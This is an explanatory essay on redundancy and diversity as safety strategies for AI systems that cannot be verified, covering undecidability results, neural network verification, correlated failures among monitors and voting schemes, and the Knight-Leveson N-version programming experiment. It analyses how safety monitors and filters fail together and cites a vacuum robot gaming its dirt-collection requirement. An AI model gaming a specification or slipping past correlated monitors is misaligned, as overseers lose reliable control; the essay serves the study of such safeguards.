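# Redundancy and diversity as safety strategies when an AI system cannot be verified

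## Verification, redundancy and diversity: the background and the argument

Redundancy and diversity are safety strategies that AI researchers have borrowed from engineering. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job or catch the same fault. Diversity means that those components differ in design, training, data or kind, so that they are less likely to fail together. If nobody can prove how a single advanced AI system will behave, safety might come from using several systems that differ enough not to fail together. This proposal depends on a pessimistic claim about what can be proved, which needs to be examined first.

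### Testing and verification

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text, an image or sensor readings as a list of numbers. In a series of layers, it multiplies and adds these with its own stored numbers, called parameters. It also applies a simple extra step between layers, and the most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The output may be a label, the next word of a text or a command to a machine. A training program sets the parameters by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the outputs score well on a measure the developers chose. The developers can therefore look up every number in the model and still be unable to tell what it will do in an untested situation.

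Testing a system in more situations can show, within limits, that failures are rare, but it cannot rule them out. Each test covers one particular input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, so even a million tests leave most possible inputs untested.

Verification is the attempt to establish, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it can receive. If *f* is the model, *X* the set of inputs and ψ the requirement on outputs, the verifier has to show that ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. In practice, verification software looks for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* for which the requirement fails, and the proof is complete once the software has ruled out every possible one. In many published verifications, *X* is only a tiny region around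 one example, such as all the images that differ imperceptibly from one photograph of a cat.

### Two locks

If a front door has two locks and either one alone keeps it shut, the second is redundant in the engineer's sense, meaning that it is a useful backup. Suppose one burglar in ten can open each lock. If burglars who can open the first lock are no more or less likely than any others to be able to open the second, the failures are independent, and one burglar in a hundred can get through both (1/10 × 1/10).

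If the householder instead buys two locks of the same model, anyone who can open the first can open the second, and one burglar in ten still gets in. Such failures are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than independence predicts. Engineers call them common-cause failures when a single shared cause produces them, as the common design does here. Diversity means buying the second lock from another maker and with a different mechanism, since the same mechanism under another brand name would not help. Its purpose is to bring the figure back down from one in ten towards one in a hundred, though how far it falls depends on the locks and the burglars.

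The arrangement of the locks matters as much as the locks themselves. If the two locks are on separate doors of the same house, the burglar needs to open only one of them. If the locks fail independently, the chance of a break-in is 19 in 100 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice what it was with one door and one lock. Proposals for AI safety use both arrangements. Some combine systems so that harm requires several failures at once, while others have systems act separately, so that one failure can be enough. Arguments for the first arrangement often do not apply to the second.

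### Why exact verification looks out of reach

The broadest argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program could do this, somebody could use it to write another program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. Henry Rice later generalised the result. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and some lack it.

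Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume a judge *J*, a program that receives an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. For every input there is at least one output that *J* accepts. Call a system aligned if it answers every input with an output that *J* accepts, and suppose that somebody has written a verifier *V* which reads the code of any system and correctly reports whether it is aligned. With the details filled in, the reduction from the halting problem runs like this:

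1. Pick any program *M* and any input *i*. Nobody knows whether *M* halts on *i*.
2. Write a new program *M′*. Whatever input *x* it receives, *M′* first sets *x* aside and runs *M* on *i*. If that run ever finishes, *M′* searches for an output that *J* accepts for *x*, and prints it.
3. If *M* halts on *i*, then *M′* answers every input acceptably, so it is aligned. If *M* runs forever, *M′* never prints anything, so it is not.
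4. Give the code of *M′* to *V*. The verdict "aligned" means that *M* halts on *i*, and the verdict "not aligned" means that it does not. *V* would solve the halting problem, so *V* cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on treating silence as a failure. If a silent program counts as harmless, *M′* can instead print an output that *J* rejects, and the verdicts swap. Melo and colleagues also give a more direct construction, in which a model runs a built-in copy of the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

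Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and in principle a bigger machine could follow it through all of them. Melo and colleagues accept this, but reply that the checking machine would have to be far bigger than the one it checks, and would then need a still bigger one to check it.

An ordinary neural network is a clearer exception to the theorem, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and always stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, one could in principle try all 2^*L* of them, but in practice there are too many. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits, so the number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits.

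Verifiers push whole ranges of inputs through the network instead of trying inputs one by one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how this can produce bounds that are too loose. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next adds the two results. The true answer is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges finds that each intermediate result lies between −2 and 2 and concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4. If the sum is required to stay below 3, the requirement holds, but this method can only return "unknown". Better methods track how the intermediate results depend on the inputs. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Splitting eventually gives an answer, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

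Better engineering is unlikely to remove that worst case. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even of networks with just one layer, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). With the fixed-width arithmetic that real chips use, the problem can become PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still, if the requirements concern individual bits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) credits this result to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer. Once a network acts repeatedly on an environment, as a robot or a software agent does, some properties become undecidable again, as *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes.

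Worst cases can be unusual, so results on actual networks matter too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from an annual competition between verifiers. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but the problems are small. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks alter only a few pixels. One benchmark is devoted to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Its two image classifiers have about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers, because their proposers shrank them with the difficulty of verification in mind. The property to verify is that the label stays the same when every pixel shifts by at most 1/255 of its range. Two other benchmarks include larger networks with transformer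 parts, but those take only four or five numbers as input. A few benchmarks cover a system's whole operating range, but their networks have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained with a method designed to make them easier to certify. For one entry, the proposer ran the winning tool on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 tasks for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, and on 14 per cent of the tasks for the worst network. The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed one returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Widely used language models have billions of parameters or more, and anything one would want to prove about them is much more complex than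 "the label stays the same".

### A result about complexity, and a problem about words

More recently, Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, aims to show that the limit does not depend on computing power. The argument measures the information in a string of bits *x* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy) as a single string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a fixed formal system *T* that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list.

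The theorem is that for all large enough *n*, *T* cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*". Suppose *T* could do so for arbitrarily large *n*. Then, for any such *n*, we could write a program that lists the proofs of *T*, stops at the first one that establishes such a statement, and prints the *x* in it. This program consists of a fixed part of length *c* plus the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits to write. It prints *x*, so *K*(*x*) is at most about *c* + log *n*. But *T* proves only truths, so *K*(*x*) is also greater than *n*. These bounds cannot both hold for large *n*, since *n* outgrows *c* + log *n*.

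Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The obstacle is entirely in the second half of the statement, the claim that *x* is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 cannot be proved beyond some threshold. A safety certificate does not need to prove that half. For example, if the policy is that a car's speed command must never exceed 30, a verifier only has to read one number in the output, however intricate the camera image in the input, and a proof of compliance exists for every compliant case. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if the stronger conclusion were true, that remedy would fail too, because some complex outputs would have no proof to attach.

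The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because every argument so far has assumed that somebody can write the requirement down. Melo and colleagues assume their judge *J* and remark that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explains why. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container, it will satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

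That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. But nobody can prove that all such mistakes are gone, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to compare ψ with. This hardly matters for a chess program or a compression library, but it matters a great deal for a system that gives medical advice, writes software and negotiates on someone's behalf. Some of the harms such a system could do would not be visible in any single output.

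### How much of the pessimism survives

Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must handle every possible program, which nobody needs, because developers can choose to build programs that are easy to check. Yampolskiy (2020) is about as pessimistic as anyone on the general question, but still grants in *On Controllability of AI* that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified from its source code. Russell and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers have checked mathematically against a formal specification.

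Melo and colleagues also conclude that a system built from parts with proofs, joined only by operations that preserve those proofs, has a proof as well. Their simplest design is a filter. A model *M* produces an output, the judge *J* inspects it, and if *J* rejects it the system gives a fixed reply that *J* accepts. Provided *M* always halts, the whole system is aligned with respect to *J*, whatever is inside *M*. If the model runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until it decides it has finished, the guarantee no longer holds unless the number of steps is limited. The filter already provides redundancy, because a bad output gets out only if *M* produces it and *J* misses it. The proof fully covers failures by *M*, but it doesn't show that *J* will catch every bad output.

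The filter also shows that checking individual outputs can be enough, without examining the system that produced them. The most impressive examples now come from mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, usually by computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, checks each step, so people who rely on a proof don't need to trust its author, whether human or machine.

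On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes to check the entire proof, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

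Software has begun to benefit in the same way. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The AI proved that compressing and then decompressing any input up to a gigabyte returns the original. AI is also speeding up the verification of neural networks. Two people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, spent two months building the tool that came second in the 2026 competition.

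When a statement can be written down precisely, proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, so any argument for redundancy that relies on the difficulty of proof will need repeated revision. A person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Proving the wrong statement repeats the problem in the vacuum cleaner example. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because mathematicians had long agreed on what it says.

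There is also the question of who checks the checker. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that this regress has no end, so more independent verifiers can raise confidence in a proof but never make it certain. The people who maintain Lean have faced this problem in practice. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that they had long advised running important proofs through several separately written checkers, hoping that a bug in one would not be in another. This combination of redundancy and diversity worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a burst of bugs turned up in the kernel and the other checkers. The community responded partly with more diversity (a public collection of checkers that now numbers 36), but Breitner thought the real fix was a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and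 wrote one.

Nobody can currently verify that a large general-purpose model is safe, mostly because no one has written a requirement that adequately defines "safe", and partly because verification would take too much computation. Some parts of such a system, and many individual outputs, can be verified.

### The argument in five premises

With the claim about verification in that form, the case for redundancy and diversity looks like this:

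1. Nobody can exactly verify a single advanced AI system.
2. Systems that developers build differently seldom fail together.
3. Designers can combine such systems so that harm needs several failures at once.
4. The protection survives adversarial optimisation: a search, by an attacker, a training process or the systems themselves, that favours the cases on which the safeguards fail.
5. People can know the joint failure rate well enough to rely on it.

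If an AI system cannot be verified, that is a reason to look for assurance other than proof, but it is not evidence that using several systems will provide that assurance. In particular, being unable to verify two copies of the same system does not make them diverse.

The best reason for doubting that anyone can verify a general-purpose system is that nobody can say exactly what it should do, and this also weakens the case for diversity. If five teams build very different vacuum cleaners to the same flawed requirement, all five machines will dump dirt on the floor. The shared specification is a common cause of failure that differences in design do not remove. How often differently built systems fail together therefore has to be measured, and the answer may well depend on which kind of failure one counts.

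Combining the systems requires another component, a rule that takes their outputs and decides what happens. This rule can be very simple, such as a majority vote, and therefore possible to verify, which is one attraction of the approach. However, the figure of one in a hundred for the two locks assumed a burglar picked at random. It doesn't measure how long a burglar who has studied both locks would take to find one technique that opens them both.

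The last premise is easy to overlook. A person can accept that a combined system is safer than any of its members and still not know whether it fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. Anyone who relies on redundancy because they have no proof of safety needs to estimate that failure rate some other way, and testing has its own limits when failures are rare.

Some authors drop the third premise and rely on a population of separate AI agents, each acting by itself, much as a society relies on many people who are not all dishonest in the same way. If ten agents each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of doing something disastrous, the chance that at least one does is nearly one in ten. Yampolskiy, in the paper on controllability, holds that multiple AIs are "harder to make safe, not easier", and treats the single system as the simpler problem. Defenders of the population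 version therefore need to claim that one agent's failure stays small or that the others can contain it, which the combined version does not require.

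## How failures combine when they are independent and when they are not

As with the two locks, how often several AI systems all fail, or at least one does, depends on whether they fail on the same cases, where a case is any single task or input. Suppose each system fails on 1 case in 100.

### Independent failures and the jury theorem

If three of these systems fail independently, the chance that all three fail on a given case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is the figure that matters when one working system is enough to prevent harm, for example when each of three monitors can block a dangerous command by itself. If the systems vote on whether to block it and the majority decides, two failures are enough for harm. There are three ways for exactly two systems to fail and one way for all three to fail, so the probability is

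3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 3 in 10,000. With five voters it falls to about 1 in 100,000, and with seven to about 1 in 3 million.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member independently has the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half. The majority of an odd-sized group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a very large group settles at the individual probability, which is more than half. If each member is right only 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 members is right about 98 per cent of the time.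 If each member is wrong more often than right, larger groups do worse.

When systems are not equally competent, a majority vote can fail more often than the best system alone, because the weaker systems can outvote it. Suppose three systems fail independently, one on 1 case in 100 and the other two on 10 in 100 each. Their majority fails on 1.18 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the best system.

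The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Similarly, two companies that work separately may train their models on the same web pages, and some cases may be harder than others for every system.

One possible way to restore independence is to compare only cases of the same kind, with the shared evidence and all other common causes held fixed. If voters also do not influence each other, their remaining errors are independent. But Condorcet's theorem then requires each voter to be right more often than wrong on every kind of case, including those where the shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich (2008) argues that no notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions, independence and competence, at once.

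The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a theorem with a weaker premise, that members' competence is high more often than it is low. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. For example, suppose 1 case in 200 is misleading, and each system gets 99.5 per cent of the misleading cases wrong and 99.5 per cent of the others right. Each system then fails on almost exactly 1 case in 100. A majority of three fails on 0.51 per cent of cases, and a majority of a million still fails on 0.5 per cent, because voting removes the systems' individual mistakes but not those that most of them make together on misleading cases.

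### Two systems with correlated failures

To measure how far two systems share their failures, write a 1 for each case on which a system fails and a 0 for each case on which it does not. The error correlation *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two language models both accept the same false claim. If the systems fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

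P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is what the rate would be if the failures were independent. The second is the covariance of the two lists, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A list of 1s and 0s in which a share *p* are 1s has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If two systems each fail on 1 case in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case with probability 0.0001. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, that probability rises by 0.3 × 0.0099 to about 0.0031, some thirty times higher. The second system then fails on 30.7 per cent of the cases the first one fails on, instead of 1 per cent.

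The same correlation increases the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the systems are more reliable. If two systems each fail on 1 case in 10,000, a correlation of 0.3 multiplies the rate at which both fail by about 3,000. If each fails on 30 cases in 100, the same correlation raises the joint rate only from 9 to 15.3 per cent.

Reducing the correlation therefore helps less when error rates are high, and it can do more harm than good. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a partner system that differs more from the first may also be less accurate. Suppose a designer replaces the second system with one whose correlation with the first is only 0.15, but which fails on 5 cases in 100. The joint failure rate rises from 0.0031 to about 0.0037.

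Even when nobody knows the correlation, the individual failure rates limit the joint one. Two systems cannot both fail more often than the better one fails, and the joint rate cannot be below *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or below zero if that is negative:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The Fréchet bounds give the lowest and highest rates at which two systems can fail together, given their individual error rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, where independence predicts a joint rate of 0.5 per cent and the maximum is 5 per cent. At that maximum the correlation is only about 0.69, because two systems with different error rates can't fail on exactly the same cases. So even when the correlation is well below 1, the worse system may catch none of the better system's failures.

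Two systems that each fail on 1 case in 100 can fail together on anywhere from zero to 1 case in 100. If their failures are independent, they fail together on 1 case in 10,000, which is near the bottom of that range. Systems that never failed together would improve on that rate by only 1 case in 10,000, while systems that always failed together would be worse by 99 cases in 10,000. A designer who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate the rate of joint failure by much more than they can overestimate it.

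The upper bound also guarantees that, if harm requires both systems to fail, the pair is no more likely to cause harm than the better system alone, however similar the two are. This assumes that adding the second system does not change how the first behaves or how people use it.

### What more systems can add

If two correlated systems are not safe enough, the obvious next step is to add more. For votes and averages, the effective number of votes measures how much this helps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from survey statistics and applies it to panels of language models. If *k* systems have an average pairwise error correlation of *r*, the effective number is

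*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal and solving for *n*. The average of *n* independent quantities, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. The average of *k* quantities with the same variance, where each pair has correlation *r*, has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

At a correlation of 0.3, three systems are worth 1.9 independent votes, ten are worth 2.7, and a hundred are worth 3.3. As the number of systems *k* grows, the total approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Here that limit is 3.33, and adding more systems with the same correlation cannot exceed it. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

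Using the number of effective votes to calculate how often all the systems fail would be a mistake. Two systems with a correlation of 0.3 have 1.54 effective votes. If each fails at a rate of 0.01, raising that rate to the power 1.54 gives about 0.0008. The true joint rate, from the formula for two systems, is almost four times higher.

For joint failures, engineers have a simple model that treats the shared cause separately. They assign a fraction of each component's failures, usually written β, to causes that make all the components fail together, and treat the remaining failures as independent. This is the common-cause fraction. Suppose that β is 10 per cent for systems that fail on 1 case in 100. A shared cause then makes every system fail on 1 case in 1,000, and each system also has its own failures on about 9 cases in 1,000. The chance that all *k* systems fail is approximately

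0.001 + 0.009^*k*.

The probability that all the systems fail together is 0.00108 for two systems, 0.0010007 for three, and almost exactly 0.001 for a hundred. Adding the third system reduces the risk by about 7 per cent, whereas it would reduce it a hundredfold if all failures were independent. With three systems, the risk is about a thousand times the one in a million that independence would give, even though the error correlation in this example is only about 0.1.

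Extra copies cannot lower the floor of 1 in 1,000, but diversity might. If a different design or different training data reduced β from 10 to 2 per cent, the floor would drop to 1 in 5,000, and two such systems would be safer than any number of the original ones. Making each system more reliable also helps, as long as it reduces failures from shared causes and not only from private ones.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always defeats every system. Nuclear engineers also use versions in which a shared cause can disable only some components, for example two out of four, but these versions need more data to estimate.

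### Why pairs are not enough

The failure rates and the correlation determine the joint failure rate exactly for two systems, but not for three or more. The table shows two sets of three systems, each tested on the same 10,000 cases. In the first set, all three systems fail together on 30 cases. In the second, each pair fails together on a different 30 cases, and the third system does not fail on those.

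| Number of cases out of 10,000 | One weakness shared by all three | A separate weakness for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each system fails | 100 | 100 |
| Any given pair fails together | 30 | 30 |
| All three fail | 30 | 0 |
| At least two fail | 30 | 90 |
| At least one fails | 240 | 210 |

Every system in both sets has the same failure rate, and every pair within a set has the same correlation, about 0.29, so someone who examined the systems two at a time could not tell the sets apart. But the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every system fails, is 3 in 1,000 for the first set and zero for the second. The second set is much safer if one working system is enough to prevent harm, but it fails three times as often as the first if the majority decides.

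Majority voting can also fail more often than a single system, which the upper Fréchet bound rules out when harm requires every system to fail. If the three systems each failed on 100 cases in 10,000, and exactly two failed in every case where any did, the majority would be wrong on 150 cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all systems fail together. The example has two versions, each with three systems that fail half the time. In the first, all three systems succeed on a quarter of the cases, and exactly two fail on each of the rest. In the second, all three fail on a quarter of the cases, and exactly one fails on each of the rest. Each pair fails together on a quarter of the cases in both versions, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three systems never all fail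 together in the first version, and they do so on a quarter of the cases in the second.

Systems can be independent in every pair without being fully independent. For example, three systems that each fail on 1 case in 100, with no correlation between any two, can still all fail together on 1 case in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate if all three were fully independent.

Statisticians can fill the gap with an assumption. A common one is that each system's performance on a case is the sum of a shared score and a private score, both following a bell curve, and that the system fails when the sum is too low. The pairwise correlation then determines how often any number of systems fail together. Chen compares this with a common-cause model that has the same failure rates and correlations. The models agree exactly for two systems. As the number of systems grows, the co-failure rate predicted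 by the bell-curve model falls towards zero, while the true rate levels off at the floor. The ratio between the two rates grows without limit, so the assumption is most misleading for large pools, which people might trust most.

The safer method is to measure the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every system fails. As Chen notes, a rule that always picks one of the systems' answers must be wrong when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate. A rule that can refuse to answer does not have this limit, but it needs some sign that the systems are wrong, and disagreement won't provide one if they all make the same mistake.

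### When one failure is enough

When systems act separately, a failure in any one of them can cause harm, so the chance that at least one fails matters. If a hundred independent systems each fail on 1 case in 100, they all work correctly with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all hundred fail on the same cases, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 per cent. If their failures tend to fall on different cases, the chance is higher than 63 per cent, and it reaches 100 per cent if each system fails on a different hundredth of the cases.

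For two systems the trade-off is exact:

P(at least one fails) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both fail).

If two systems' individual failure rates stay the same, making the systems more diverse lowers the chance that both fail and raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. If each fails on 1 case in 100, at least one fails on 1 per cent of cases when the systems are identical, 1.69 per cent when the correlation between their failures is 0.3, and 1.99 per cent when their failures are independent.

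With more systems, the trade-off is less strict. In the table, the set with separate weaknesses has fewer cases where all three systems fail and fewer where at least one fails. But moving from identical systems to independent ones always lowers the chance that all fail and raises the chance that at least one does.

Correlation does not change the average number of failures. A hundred systems that each fail on 1 case in 100 produce an average of one failure per case. If they fail independently, most cases have at most two failures, whereas if they are identical, all hundred fail together on 1 case in 100 and none fail on the rest. Whether diversity reduces the average harm depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Diversity makes no difference if ten failures do exactly ten times the harm of one. It helps if the harm stays small until many systems fail together, and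 it makes things worse if a single failure is already catastrophic.

Independence between monitors can make one kind of error rarer and another more common. Suppose that three independent monitors each miss 1 per cent of dangerous commands and mistakenly block 1 per cent of harmless ones. If any one monitor can block a command, a dangerous command gets through only when all three miss it, which happens one time in a million. But a single false alarm blocks a harmless command, so together they block 2.97 per cent of harmless commands. Three identical monitors would all make the same mistakes, so they would miss 1 per cent of dangerous commands and block 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the independent monitors decide by majority vote instead, both error rates are about 3 in 10,000. This means far fewer false alarms, but about three hundred times as many missed dangers as when any one monitor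 can block a command.

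## Engineering experience: separately written programs and unlike backup systems

For decades, software engineers have measured how often separately built systems fail on the same cases. This work began because a backup computer that runs a copy of the same program offers no protection against mistakes in that program. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and a voter passes on the majority output.

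Advocates of multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and they hoped for large savings. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, lists some proposals for achieving them. Developers could accept less reliable versions and rely on voting among them to compensate. They could test versions by running them against each other and treating agreement as proof of correctness. Someone had also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

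### The Knight-Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. To test this, they had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points of simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions (most of them geometric, such as whether three points lie on a straight line) and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

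The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or got any of its 241 true-or-false outputs wrong.

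Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 joint failures would have been expected. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above that, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

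The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped completely. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program written across the country in Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can treat one point as a corner and measure the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student overlooked the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program also failed on all 37 of the second's cases. Other shared mistakes did less damage. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,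 which can go wrong when the computer rounds numbers. This fault made two or more programs fail on the same case only eight times.

Voting still helped a lot. The published counts imply that the average trio of programs, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 37 cases in a million, 19 times better than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in a million. One bad program produced 51 per cent of all the failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. But the other 26 programs averaged 358 failures each, nearly ten times as many as the average trio, so voting must have removed many of their failures too.

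However, a buyer has to install a particular trio, which may be less reliable than the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some trios in the experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A buyer with three versions would not know whether theirs was one of these trios.

### The objections and the reply

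Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment in a series of papers and talks. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and that a rigorous version of N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were much more reliable than those in earlier experiments at Avizienis's own university, UCLA. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27 per cent of cases, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the cases may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which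 extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This makes sense if testers overlook the same things as programmers.

The critics also said that their own results were different. In a UCLA study with the company Honeywell, programmers wrote six versions of a program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that the study had counted faults in the code, whereas a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same cases. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the six teams little room to differ.

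The best evidence against the critics came from a larger experiment that NASA led, in which Kelly himself took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 cases. They also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The average version failed on 60 cases in 10,000, and the average group of three voting versions failed on 2 in 10,000. Voting again reduced failures greatly, but by less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

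Joseph argued that if two programs out of three fail but give different wrong answers, no majority forms, and the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Their reply is strong for an aircraft about to land but weaker for a system that can stop safely. A Swedish railway controller in the Gothenburg area ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous. The distinction between matching and differing errors made no difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because two programs that get the same true-or-false output wrong must give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each output and got identical results.

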